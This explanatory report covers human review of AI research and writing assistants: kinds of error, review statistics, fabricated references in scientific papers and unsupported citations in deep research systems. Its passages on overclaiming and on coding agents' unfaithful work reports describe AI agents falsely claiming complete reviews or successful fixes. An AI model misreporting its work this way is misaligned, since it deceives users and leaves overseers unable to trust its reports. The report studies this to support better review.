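# Human Review and Error Correction of AI Research and Writing Assistants

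## What human review of AI research and writing has to catch

An AI research assistant searches, reads, calculates or analyses to answer a research question. An AI writing assistant drafts, edits or summarises text. Many products do both. Deep research systems, the most elaborate research assistants, search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations. Some people work through a text together with the assistant, while others delegate, handing over a whole task and coming back for the result. Either way, a person is accountable for what gets published. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, give the usual reason an AI system cannot be an author, that authorship requires accountability. Human review is the check that the accountable person, a colleague or an editor makes before anyone relies on the text.

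### How fluent text comes to be false

The assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. A model writes by repeating that prediction, without looking up facts. It rarely gets grammar or spelling wrong because they follow common patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in the training text once or never. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified setting, the share of such facts a model gets wrong after this first stage of training is at least about the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong, in sentences as smooth as the correct ones. These confident falsehoods are usually called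 hallucinations. Later training makes them less frequent, but most tests of models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure, and developers choose models by those scores.

Search helps a good deal, because an assistant can retrieve a paper instead of making up a plausible title for one. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) tested AI systems on physics literature and counted the references they found that a human expert had not. ChatGPT Deep Research, OpenAI's deep research system, invented none of its references, and 78% of them were perfect. But the retrieved page may be wrong. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recounts how Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The assistant's text may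 also fail to match the page. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, put 950 deliberately hard questions about law, research, medicine and coding to a range of models and checked the citations. The best system in the test was Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, with search. About 30% of its claims still lacked support, compared with about 60% without search. Everyday questions would give lower figures.

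### Five kinds of error

Suppose a city council wants a report on free school meals, and an official gives the job to an AI research assistant. The report could contain any of these errors.

| Kind of error | Invented example | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact or reference | A footnote to a 2019 article on meals and attendance that nobody wrote | A lookup |
| Unsupported citation | "Free meals raise attendance nationwide", with a citation of a real study of one school | The cited source |
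| Faulty reasoning or calculation | "Take-up rose from 40% to 50%, an increase of 10%" | Expertise |
| False report of work done | "All costs verified against the budget", when the assistant never opened the budget | The work log |
| Failure of judgement | Three accurate pages on the history of school kitchens, for councillors who must vote on cost | Knowledge of the purpose |

A fabricated reference, which cites a work that does not exist, is the easiest of these errors to find. Anyone with a library catalogue can check for one without knowing the subject. Invented facts without a citation take longer because the reviewer has to find an authority to compare them with. Sharpton and colleagues recommend being suspicious of precise statistics without a source and of unfamiliar citations in the reviewer's own field. They also warn against asking the model to verify its own citations, since it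 will confirm the invented ones.

An unsupported citation names a real source that does not say what the text claims, so it passes a check that the source exists. One answer in the test by Fan and colleagues cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual quiz questions, for the statement that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation details were correct, but the questions were meant to have answers that do not change over time. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts such misrepresentations into nine categories. Some are visible on the surface, such as a changed number or a reversed finding. Others require the reviewer to understand the passage, as when a result about Twitter becomes a result about all social media, or when the source supports only half of a sentence. Researchers measure this problem with citation recall, the share of claims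 needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources.

Human authors also make citation errors, so their work is not an error-free standard of comparison. Liu and colleagues cite a review of the medical literature that found a total quotation error rate of 25.4%. Checking citations also depends on access to the sources. Automated checkers were nearly perfect when they could open the cited paper, but only 66% to 80% accurate when it was behind a paywall, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

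A reviewer may have no source to check faulty reasoning against, and must redo the step or know the subject well enough to see that it fails. Most readers can work out that a rise in take-up from 40% to 50% is an increase of ten percentage points, or 25%. Errors are harder to catch when every later step follows correctly from an early false premise, or when a program runs without an error message but returns the wrong number. Sharpton and colleagues advise checking the premises before the logic, and trying the method on a case whose answer is already known. They argue that researchers working outside their own field cannot tell whether a confident statement is true and should bring in someone who can. In mathematics, a partial solution is to write a formal proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step.

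To catch false reports of work, the reviewer needs a log of the files the assistant opened and the searches and commands it ran, because neither a library nor expertise will reveal what the assistant did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used such logs to test twelve models on five review jobs, including a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. All the files fitted within each model's working memory, and a file counted as covered if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Even so, the agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response misled the user, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. Runs with a false claim of completeness also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that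 covered every file.

Coding agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the session records and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one session, an agent reported that it had repaired a database's start-up, but its new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user found out only by restarting the server and seeing the old errors again. When users challenged a claim, resolving it took, on average, 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's running time.

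Every sentence in a text may be true and the text can still show poor judgement, because it is irrelevant, badly framed or wrong for its reader. Only someone who knows the text's purpose can see this, and assistants often don't know it because nobody told them. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare AI output with the work of human experts on realistic office tasks. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, omitting details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did worse. Omissions are also failures of judgement, and they are hard to catch for a reviewer who checks a text sentence by sentence. In a Yale School of Medicine study that Axios described in May 2026 in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, AI-drafted clinical notes often left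 out details such as how long a symptom had lasted. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, found in decades of research on human error that people detect omissions at very low rates.

Reviewers rely largely on tacit judgement to catch this last kind of error. Tacit judgement is skilled judgement that a person can exercise but cannot fully state as rules. An editor can see that a paragraph will annoy its reader, and a scientist can see that a correct result is not worth a paper, but neither could write a test that a newcomer could apply as successfully. Research taste is tacit judgement about which questions and approaches are worth pursuing.

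### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of a text's errors that the reviewer finds. Panko gives an average rate of 60% for nine experiments on spreadsheet inspection. At that rate, a reviewer checking a report with 10 wrong claims would find six on average and miss four. A second reviewer with the same rate, working independently, would find 60% of those four, leaving 1.6 on average. In general, *k* independent reviewers with detection rate *d* leave an average fraction (1 − *d*)^*k* of the errors.

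Assuming that reviewers miss errors independently overstates how many they catch together, because an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the next. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of five easy errors and a 30% chance of catching each of the other five. Each reviewer still catches 60% on average, but two reviewers leave an average of 2.5 of the ten errors, nearly all of them hard ones. If both miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and four errors remain. Real teams fall between independence and complete overlap. In an experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. If the three members' misses had been independent, they would have found 95%.

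Reviewers short of time often check a sample. If they pick 20 of the 200 claims at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten errors is about 66%. If they recognise only 60% of the errors they check, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 47%. On average the sample contains one error, so the other nine stay in the report. Sampling therefore corrects very little, though it can show that a report needs a full review.

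A few clean checks are also weak evidence that the error rate is low. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a standard statistical rule to when a reviewer may stop checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*, the reviewer needs roughly 3/*q* checks on the same kind of work, all of them clean. For an error rate below 1%, that means about 300 checks. Twenty clean checks rule out only error rates above about 14%.

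Choosing what to check works better than checking at random when some errors have worse consequences than others. Sharpton and colleagues base the amount of checking on how easily someone can verify the output, whether the reviewer has the expertise to judge it, and what happens if it is wrong. In the school meals report, a reviewer would recalculate the cost estimate in full and read the history of kitchens quickly.

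### When an assistant saves time

An assistant saves time only if instructing it, waiting for it, and checking and repairing its work take less time in total than doing the job without it.

The tasks in *GDPval* show how large the right-hand side of that inequality can be. A human expert took 404 minutes on average, while GPT-5 took about 4.5, making it about 90 times faster. But an expert needed 109 minutes to assess the result, and graders preferred it to the human's work only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. For the older GPT-4o, which had a 12.5% success rate, Patwardhan and colleagues calculated a speedup of 0.87, meaning that using the model was slower than working without it.

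It is harsh to assume that every rejected draft must be redone from scratch, since many need only a small correction, and models have improved greatly since then. Better drafts reduce repair time but not review time. Lijo points out that if every result still gets 109 minutes of review, even a perfect and instantaneous model makes the work at most 404/109, or about 3.7, times faster.

Skipping the check is also an easy way to meet the condition. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other accepts it because it looks good and finishes in six. The second analyst has passed the two wrong figures on to whoever relies on the brief, and the time those errors take up later should be counted too. If an assistant saves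 18 minutes per task but three extra errors per hundred tasks go uncaught, using it saves time overall only when an uncaught error takes less than 600 minutes to put right.

The same reasoning shows when to stop checking. In Lijo's mathematical model, each minute of checking finds a fixed fraction of the remaining errors, so each minute finds less than the one before. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix during review, and ten hours to fix if the reviewer misses it. Another minute of checking then saves more time than it takes as long as the chance that an error remains is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. This threshold is the same however good the original draft was. A better draft therefore reaches it sooner but is just as likely to contain an error when checking stops, unless the draft was already below the threshold and not worth checking.

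Reviewers who trust the assistant too much stop checking early. The second analyst is an example of overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that the person could and should have rejected. With the numbers above, a reviewer who believes that drafts are ten times more reliable than they are can save about 12 minutes of working time per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall, counting the extra escaped errors. Lijo tested a version of this with an AI model as the reviewer. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, no wrong figure got through. When it gave 3%, the model checked far less, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

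## Invented references in scientific papers

Fabricated references are easy to check for, so the number that reach print shows how often somebody looks. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from four collections. Three are preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles, of which they took a 10% random sample.

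### Counting references that match nothing

The researchers extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of scholarly work. They counted a title with close enough wording as a match, and 95.1% of references passed. Many of the rest were non-academic sources, such as websites, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. Removing the non-academic items with a small language model cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and a second search with cleaner titles cut it to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar for the remaining references and passed those with a clear match or with a title that matched a work cited by several papers.

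A real reference can fail all these steps if it is an obscure book or if a formatting error garbled its title. Unmatched references were about equally common every year until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess over it. If 1.0% of references had failed to match in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of references in 2025 were invented, but they could not identify which ones. This method avoids judging each unmatched reference individually, which would wrongly accuse many authors who cite obscure works.

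The estimate assumes that ordinary failures stayed as common as before, so it would be too high if authors had also begun to cite more uncatalogued works for some other reason. But the excess was larger in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same held for individual papers, so language models are probably the main cause. Because the method checks only titles, it also misses references that give a real title with invented authors.

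| Collection | Estimated fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate the total for 2025 at 146,932, assuming that the trend continued to December. The arXiv papers they studied have about 30 references each, so a rate of 0.39% means roughly one fabricated reference for every eight or nine papers.

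### Who makes these errors

Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase in invented references came from papers with only a few bad references, rather than from a few people posting machine-written papers full of them. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by 0.1 points. PubMed Central had the same pattern. SSRN had more heavily affected papers, with their share rising by 2.0 points, but the share of lightly affected papers rose by 7.4 points.

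This probably happens because assistants suggest a mix of real and invented works, and authors keep some without looking them up. Spot checks can therefore easily miss an invented reference. If one reference in a list of 40 is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 12.5% chance of picking it.

Less experienced authors cite invented references more often. Zhao and colleagues compared affected papers with others from the same field and period, looking at the last author, who in many fields is the senior one. By 2022, last authors on affected papers had 62% fewer publications than the comparison group on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 they were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large teams. Someone new to a field is less likely to notice that a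 title is unfamiliar, and a single author has no colleague who might notice it for them.

Even experts can miss invented references. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, by the journalist 林 (2026), Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, describes using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Topaz knew that chatbots invent sources and checked all the citations, but the journal's editor questioned one, and it turned out that the chatbot had added a work that did not exist. Invented references look real because they have correct formatting, plausible dates and the names of real specialists. When Zhao and colleagues could link the names in a fabricated reference to real researchers, those researchers had published 69% more than the people named in comparable real citations.

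### What moderation and peer review let through

Volunteer moderators screen arXiv submissions to keep out unsuitable papers, but they are not expected to check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Papers with fabricated references evidently tend to have other faults that moderators do notice. Even so, 78.8% of fabricated references got through moderation.

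Journal review did no better at removing fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. The sample excludes papers that no journal accepted, so peer review may have kept out more fabricated references by rejecting whole papers. A journal's standing offers limited protection. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had lower rates of fabricated references and the least influential tenth had higher rates, but among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

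Reviewers have little time to check references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes language processing conferences where reviewers must judge many papers on unfamiliar topics within a few weeks, and where organisers may reject a reviewer's own submission if a review is late. A specialist might notice an invented paper in their own area, but would have to look up each citation outside it.

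Few papers with invented references are corrected after publication. Topaz, who led a May 2026 *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers, told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers it flagged remained uncorrected. Publishers do act in extreme cases. According to the librarian Aaron Tay, Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references.

Uncorrected references make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar builds some of its entries from the reference lists of papers, so a work that exists only in a reference list can get an entry of its own. Sakai and colleagues found one for a paper called "Distraction-based attack prompts", which other authors have cited, supposedly from a 2024 conference whose proceedings contain no such paper. Anyone who finds that entry may reasonably conclude that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries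 had multiplied since 2024 in all four collections. The same problem affects their own count, because its last step accepts any title that several papers cite. A safer check is to open the paper itself, or its record at the publisher or conference.

### Why other counts differ

Topaz and colleagues examined nearly 2.5 million open-access papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to the summary in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025. The rate reached one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

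These numbers are far below those of Zhao and colleagues for the same kind of literature. Tay gives the Lancet rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues put the rate at 0.27% of references in their sample of PubMed Central papers, which have about 51 references each. That comes to nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, more than 25 times the Lancet rate.

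Most of the gap probably comes from which references each team examined. The Lancet audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and an invented article will usually not have one. Topaz and colleagues also had to be confident about each case. They used AI to separate fabrications from ordinary slips such as shortened titles, and people then checked a portion of the results. Topaz gives the accuracy as 91%. The validation measured how many flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabrications the system missed. The Lancet count is therefore a minimum, made up mostly of genuine cases, and Zhao and colleagues give a better estimate of the total. Both teams found that the steep rise began in mid-2024. Topaz attributes the delay after ChatGPT's release to the 100 to 200 days that biomedical journals take to publish a paper, but the rate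 of invented references turned upward at the same time on arXiv, where papers do not wait for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants which search and compile citations automatically came into use around then.

Sakai and colleagues studied all 17,842 papers from three leading language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers checked these by hand, stopping at the first fabricated one in each paper. They found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The 2025 total is 2.59% of that year's papers, or about one in 39, compared with one in 458 in the Lancet audit for the same year.

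People who do research on language models presumably use them more, and Zhao and colleagues found high rates in computer science generally. Sakai and colleagues also used a wider definition, counting a reference as fabricated if a similar paper existed but at least two important details, such as the authors and the venue, matched no reliable source. But they looked mainly at citations of arXiv and of their own field's conferences, so they will have missed invented works attributed to other outlets.

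Other counts also depend on how a fabricated reference is defined. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, confirmed 30 fabricated references among 464 candidates. One of the 30 gave the correct title and venue of a real paper but an entirely wrong list of authors. Zhao and colleagues would not have counted it as fabricated. They cite a report by the AI-detection company GPTZero of 100 hallucinations in papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. That figure is a number of errors found, so it cannot be compared with a share of papers.

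### Corrupted details of real works

Many bad references point to a real work but get its details wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how often this happens when a researcher asks an assistant for a real paper's BibTeX entry, a format many scientists use to store references. They gave the title and first author of 931 papers to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, and checked nine details such as the year, venue and page numbers.

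The models got 83.6% of the details right, but they got every detail right in only 50.9% of the entries. Most of the errors were omissions, and about 6% of all details were wrong or only partly right. The models got 92.7% of details right for famous papers from 2010 to 2022, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. They had searched the web for nearly every entry, so the gap suggests they still relied on memory for the famous papers. Sometimes a single detail was wrong, and sometimes the authors, title and venue were all wrong because the model had supplied the record of a different paper.

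Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a remedy in which a program fetched each paper's official record and the model then revised its draft entry to match. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been correct. Letting the model call the same program while it was still searching helped less and introduced errors into 4.8% of them. An author can avoid the problem by downloading the entry from the publisher.

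### Penalties and automated checks

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI output, such as fabricated references or a chatbot's remarks left in the text. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that an algorithm picks out suspect papers and readers can report others. After a year an author can ask for reinstatement, but arXiv may then accept only work that has passed peer review, typically for the next three submissions. Co-authors normally share the responsibility, though arXiv would not suspend a whole collaboration of thousands over one bad paper. Sigurðsson describes the ban as enforcing existing rules.

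The headline of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* quotes one response to the ban. Sigurðsson partly accepts the objection that the ban is unenforceable, saying that detection tools have a short useful life because AI improves and users adapt. Fabricated references should be easier to prove than other kinds of AI text, since arXiv can show that a cited paper does not exist without showing who or what wrote the sentence citing it.

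It is unknown whether the ban has reduced invented references. Sigurðsson did not tell CERN Courier how many suspensions there had been, and both large audits stop before May 2026. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv's monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that at the start of October it limited each author to two a month because its moderators could not keep up. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,000 submissions that October. These totals do not measure fabricated references, but they mean the same volunteers have more papers to check. In late November, the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Better assistants could make that true, since ChatGPT Deep Research invented none in the physics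 test described earlier. However, the latest audited rate, for early 2026, was the highest so far.

*The Lancet* screens reference lists at submission. Its deputy editor Sabine Kleinert told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that the journal rejects papers with inappropriate hallucinated citations, even those it had begun to accept, and that current tools do not always recognise a convincing fake. Conferences leave corrections largely to authors. Sakai and colleagues point out that when a reviewer asks for a correction, it is often unclear whether the final version includes it. They propose that language-processing conferences add a reference checker to the software authors already use to check formatting, and that organisers run the checker on every submission.

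Reference checkers look up each entry in catalogues such as Crossref and OpenAlex and flag any that do not match. Nearly all references are genuine, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. The Lancet audit covered 97.1 million references, so a checker that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in a thousand would have raised about 97,000 false alarms while looking for some 4,000 fabrications. In the study by Sakai and colleagues, 90% of the flagged papers contained no fabricated reference. The share that did contain one rose with the number of flags, from about 5% of papers with one flag to 61% of those with four and all of those with nine or more. An editor short of time can start with the papers that have several flags, but would miss many cases by stopping there, because two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two.

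Some academic search tools prevent invented references. Tay describes a common design in which the system retrieves real papers and labels each one, the model cites them by label, and ordinary code rejects any label not on the list. Tay ran 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker, which flagged seven as suspicious. All seven were real works with faulty records. This design can still produce citations that don't support the claims they're attached to, because the code confirms only that the system retrieved the paper.

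### Clerical slip or unread source

Sakai and colleagues argue that correcting these errors is enough and that authors should not be punished for them. Citation mistakes are much older than AI, and an author can pick up an invented entry from Google Scholar without using a chatbot. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they copy BibTeX entries without checking them. The affected conference papers had also passed review because of their own results, which a bad entry among 40 references seldom changes.

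A fabricated reference, unlike a wrong page number, shows that the author did not read the cited paper, because the paper does not exist. An author can read a real paper carefully and still mistype the page. The sentence that cites a fabricated paper loses that support, and the reader has to wonder which of the other sources the author read. Sakai and colleagues accept that authors who cite fabricated references did not consult the originals. Dietterich goes further and concludes that "we can't trust anything in the paper".

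That is too strong for many of the cases counted here. An author may have read a real paper, then asked an assistant for the BibTeX entry and received one with the wrong authors and venue. Under the wider definition, this counts as a fabricated reference even though the author read the source. An editor can usually identify these cases by asking for a copy of the cited paper. If the author can provide it, only the entry needs to be corrected. Otherwise, the author has to find other evidence for the claim or remove it.

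Invented references are most harmful in review articles, which doctors and guideline writers use as summaries of the evidence. Topaz and colleagues found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers.

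## Deep research reports whose sources do not support the text

Deep research reports often cite sources that do not support the text. The systems can read hundreds of pages and rewrite what they find several times before anyone sees the report, and each rewrite can change a claim so that its source no longer supports it.

### From web page to report

A deep research system divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and its own share of the material. In AI-Q, an open-source system from the chip company Nvidia, a planner outlines the report. Researchers send queries to a searcher, which finds web pages and reduces them to short excerpts and a summary. Each researcher writes cited notes from this material, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report without reading the full pages.

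In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone and trace one false claim back to the searcher. The searcher wrote in its summary that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into joint databases for military and civilian users, which none of the retrieved articles stated. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the URLs of two real articles. The orchestrator condensed the researcher's note accurately and kept both citations, so checking the report against the notes would not have revealed the error.

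In another case, the researcher invented a procedure, including commands, for resizing a Google cloud cluster on a schedule, and cited Google's real documentation for it. The orchestrator shortened this to a general remark about "scheduled bounds on node pools" and kept the citation. A programmer could have tried the invented commands and seen them fail, but the report left them out.

Sometimes a claim has a source, but the text does not cite it. A researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter for the company's plan to keep its major holdings, but the orchestrator dropped the citation when it paraphrased the sentence. Another note cited a PwC press release for a $1 billion investment in AI, then added that this was about 0.5% of annual fee income, a figure from other pages that the note did not cite.

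### Testing each agent against its own input

Citation recall compares a finished report with its sources, so it shows that a sentence lacks support but not where the support was lost. Hirsch and colleagues therefore take one sentence that an agent wrote and compare it only with what that agent received, assuming that the input was correct. A language model, GPT-5 mini, makes the comparison in four steps:

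1. It copies out every passage in the input that supports the sentence. If the passages do not fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. It discards the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these are not enough to support it, the error is *insufficient citations*.

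To trace a bad sentence in the final report, the researchers first test the orchestrator. If it passes, they test the agent that wrote the passages it relied on, and continue until an agent fails. In the Space Force example, the orchestrator and the researcher agent pass and the searcher agent fails.

Graduate students labelled 50 AI-Q sentences by hand. Two students labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The automatic label matched the human one for 76% of the sentences. That level of agreement is high enough to show large differences between agents, but small differences could be noise.

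Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on the *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) leaderboard in May 2026. They used 20 of the benchmark's research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per system for each question.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied passages | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
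| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which drafts chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

*Share of sampled sentences or passages with an error*

Nearly all the low figures belong to agents that condense one page at a time. AI-Q's written summaries are the exception among the searchers because each combines all the pages returned for a query. The choice of model also matters. AI-Q's orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2 and its researcher on a much smaller model, while TrajectoryKit used a small model throughout. Hirsch and colleagues did not vary the models separately, so they cannot say how much of the difference each cause explains.

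In the final reports, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator was assigned 84.7% of AI-Q's errors, although the researcher agent made mistakes far more often. This is partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. The tracing method also stops at the first agent that fails, so if the researcher gets a sentence wrong and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is counted as the orchestrator's.

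This kind of tracing needs a full log of the run, which readers rarely have. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems, mostly for computing research, and found that the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run are public for only 38% of them.

### Missing citations and false statements

At a citation recall of 58.7%, the other 41.3% of claims needing a citation lack full support from one, though they may still be true. Only about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Multiplying 41.3% by 31% suggests that roughly 13% of the claims needing a citation contained something the agent had not found in its input.

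Some sentences that failed the first step may still be true. One described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for food safety. Two of the sentence's points were missing from the orchestrator's notes, but the cited article does discuss some of this material, which may have come from the model's training data.

Some of MS-Agent's citation problems were clerical, with citations that gave the code number of an internal note, which means nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit's problems were more serious, as 95% of its errors were hallucinations, and it often cited sources for invented statistics that they did not contain. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality, so good writing did not indicate sound citations.

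*DREAM* (2026) found a similar gap between citation quality and factual accuracy. Smolagents Open Deep Research had the highest factuality score (58.15) among three open-source systems, but scored only 4.78 for citation integrity because it rarely cited sources for its claims.

Some published scores exclude uncited claims. Citation accuracy in *DeepResearch Bench*, for example, is the percentage of statements with links that are supported by the linked pages. Systems score between 78% and 94% on this measure, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. A system that stopped citing its doubtful claims would score higher without becoming more reliable.

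Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on AI-Q, this time with 50 questions. One added a single instruction for the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. The other replaced the researchers' notes with passages copied from the pages. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% with the instruction and 69.7% with the passages, and report quality stayed the same. Each of these figures has a standard error of three to four points, so the true gain could be noticeably smaller or larger than five points. With either repair, about three in ten claims still lacked support.

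### Checking a date in a competition case

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2025 versions of four commercial deep research products on stock analysis of 25 large American companies. One report stated that in February 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace and closed its investigation. The report cited the government's page on the case, whose timetable gives the closing date as 3 November.

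The link works, so a dead-link checker would pass it. The page is official, covers the right investigation, and confirms that the authority published a decision on commitments and closed the case, so a reader checking the gist would be satisfied. A reader would find the error only by checking the date as a separate claim against the timetable, which takes a minute at most.

Two other examples from the same study fail in different places:

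| Claim | Does the link open? | Does the page state the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UK closed its Amazon inquiry in February 2024 | Yes | No, it gives 3 November | No |
| Synopsys's purchase of Ansys was worth about $35 billion | No | There is no page | Yes |
| Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding | Yes | No, it does not mention shares outstanding | Yes |

Haque and colleagues also had language models compare every extracted claim with its cited page. When the products followed one firm's report format, the pages supported 86.0% of claims from OpenAI's product, 75.6% from Perplexity's, 69.6% from Google's Gemini and 53.2% from xAI's Grok. With a second firm's format, Gemini's figure fell to 45.0%, mainly because 43.3% of its claims had links that were inaccessible, too general or liable to change. Numerical claims were supported less often than descriptive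 claims in seven of the eight combinations of product and format.

### Web addresses that never existed

The link for the Ansys claim was dead, and Haque and colleagues found no record of it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* applies the same test on a large scale, counting a dead address as invented if the archive has no copy of it. In reports from 2025, 13.3% of the addresses from Gemini's deep research product counted as invented, compared with 3.5% from OpenAI's. Across all ten systems tested, 5% to 18% of addresses did not open, and 3% to 13% counted as invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of the addresses counted as invented will have been real pages that it never saved.

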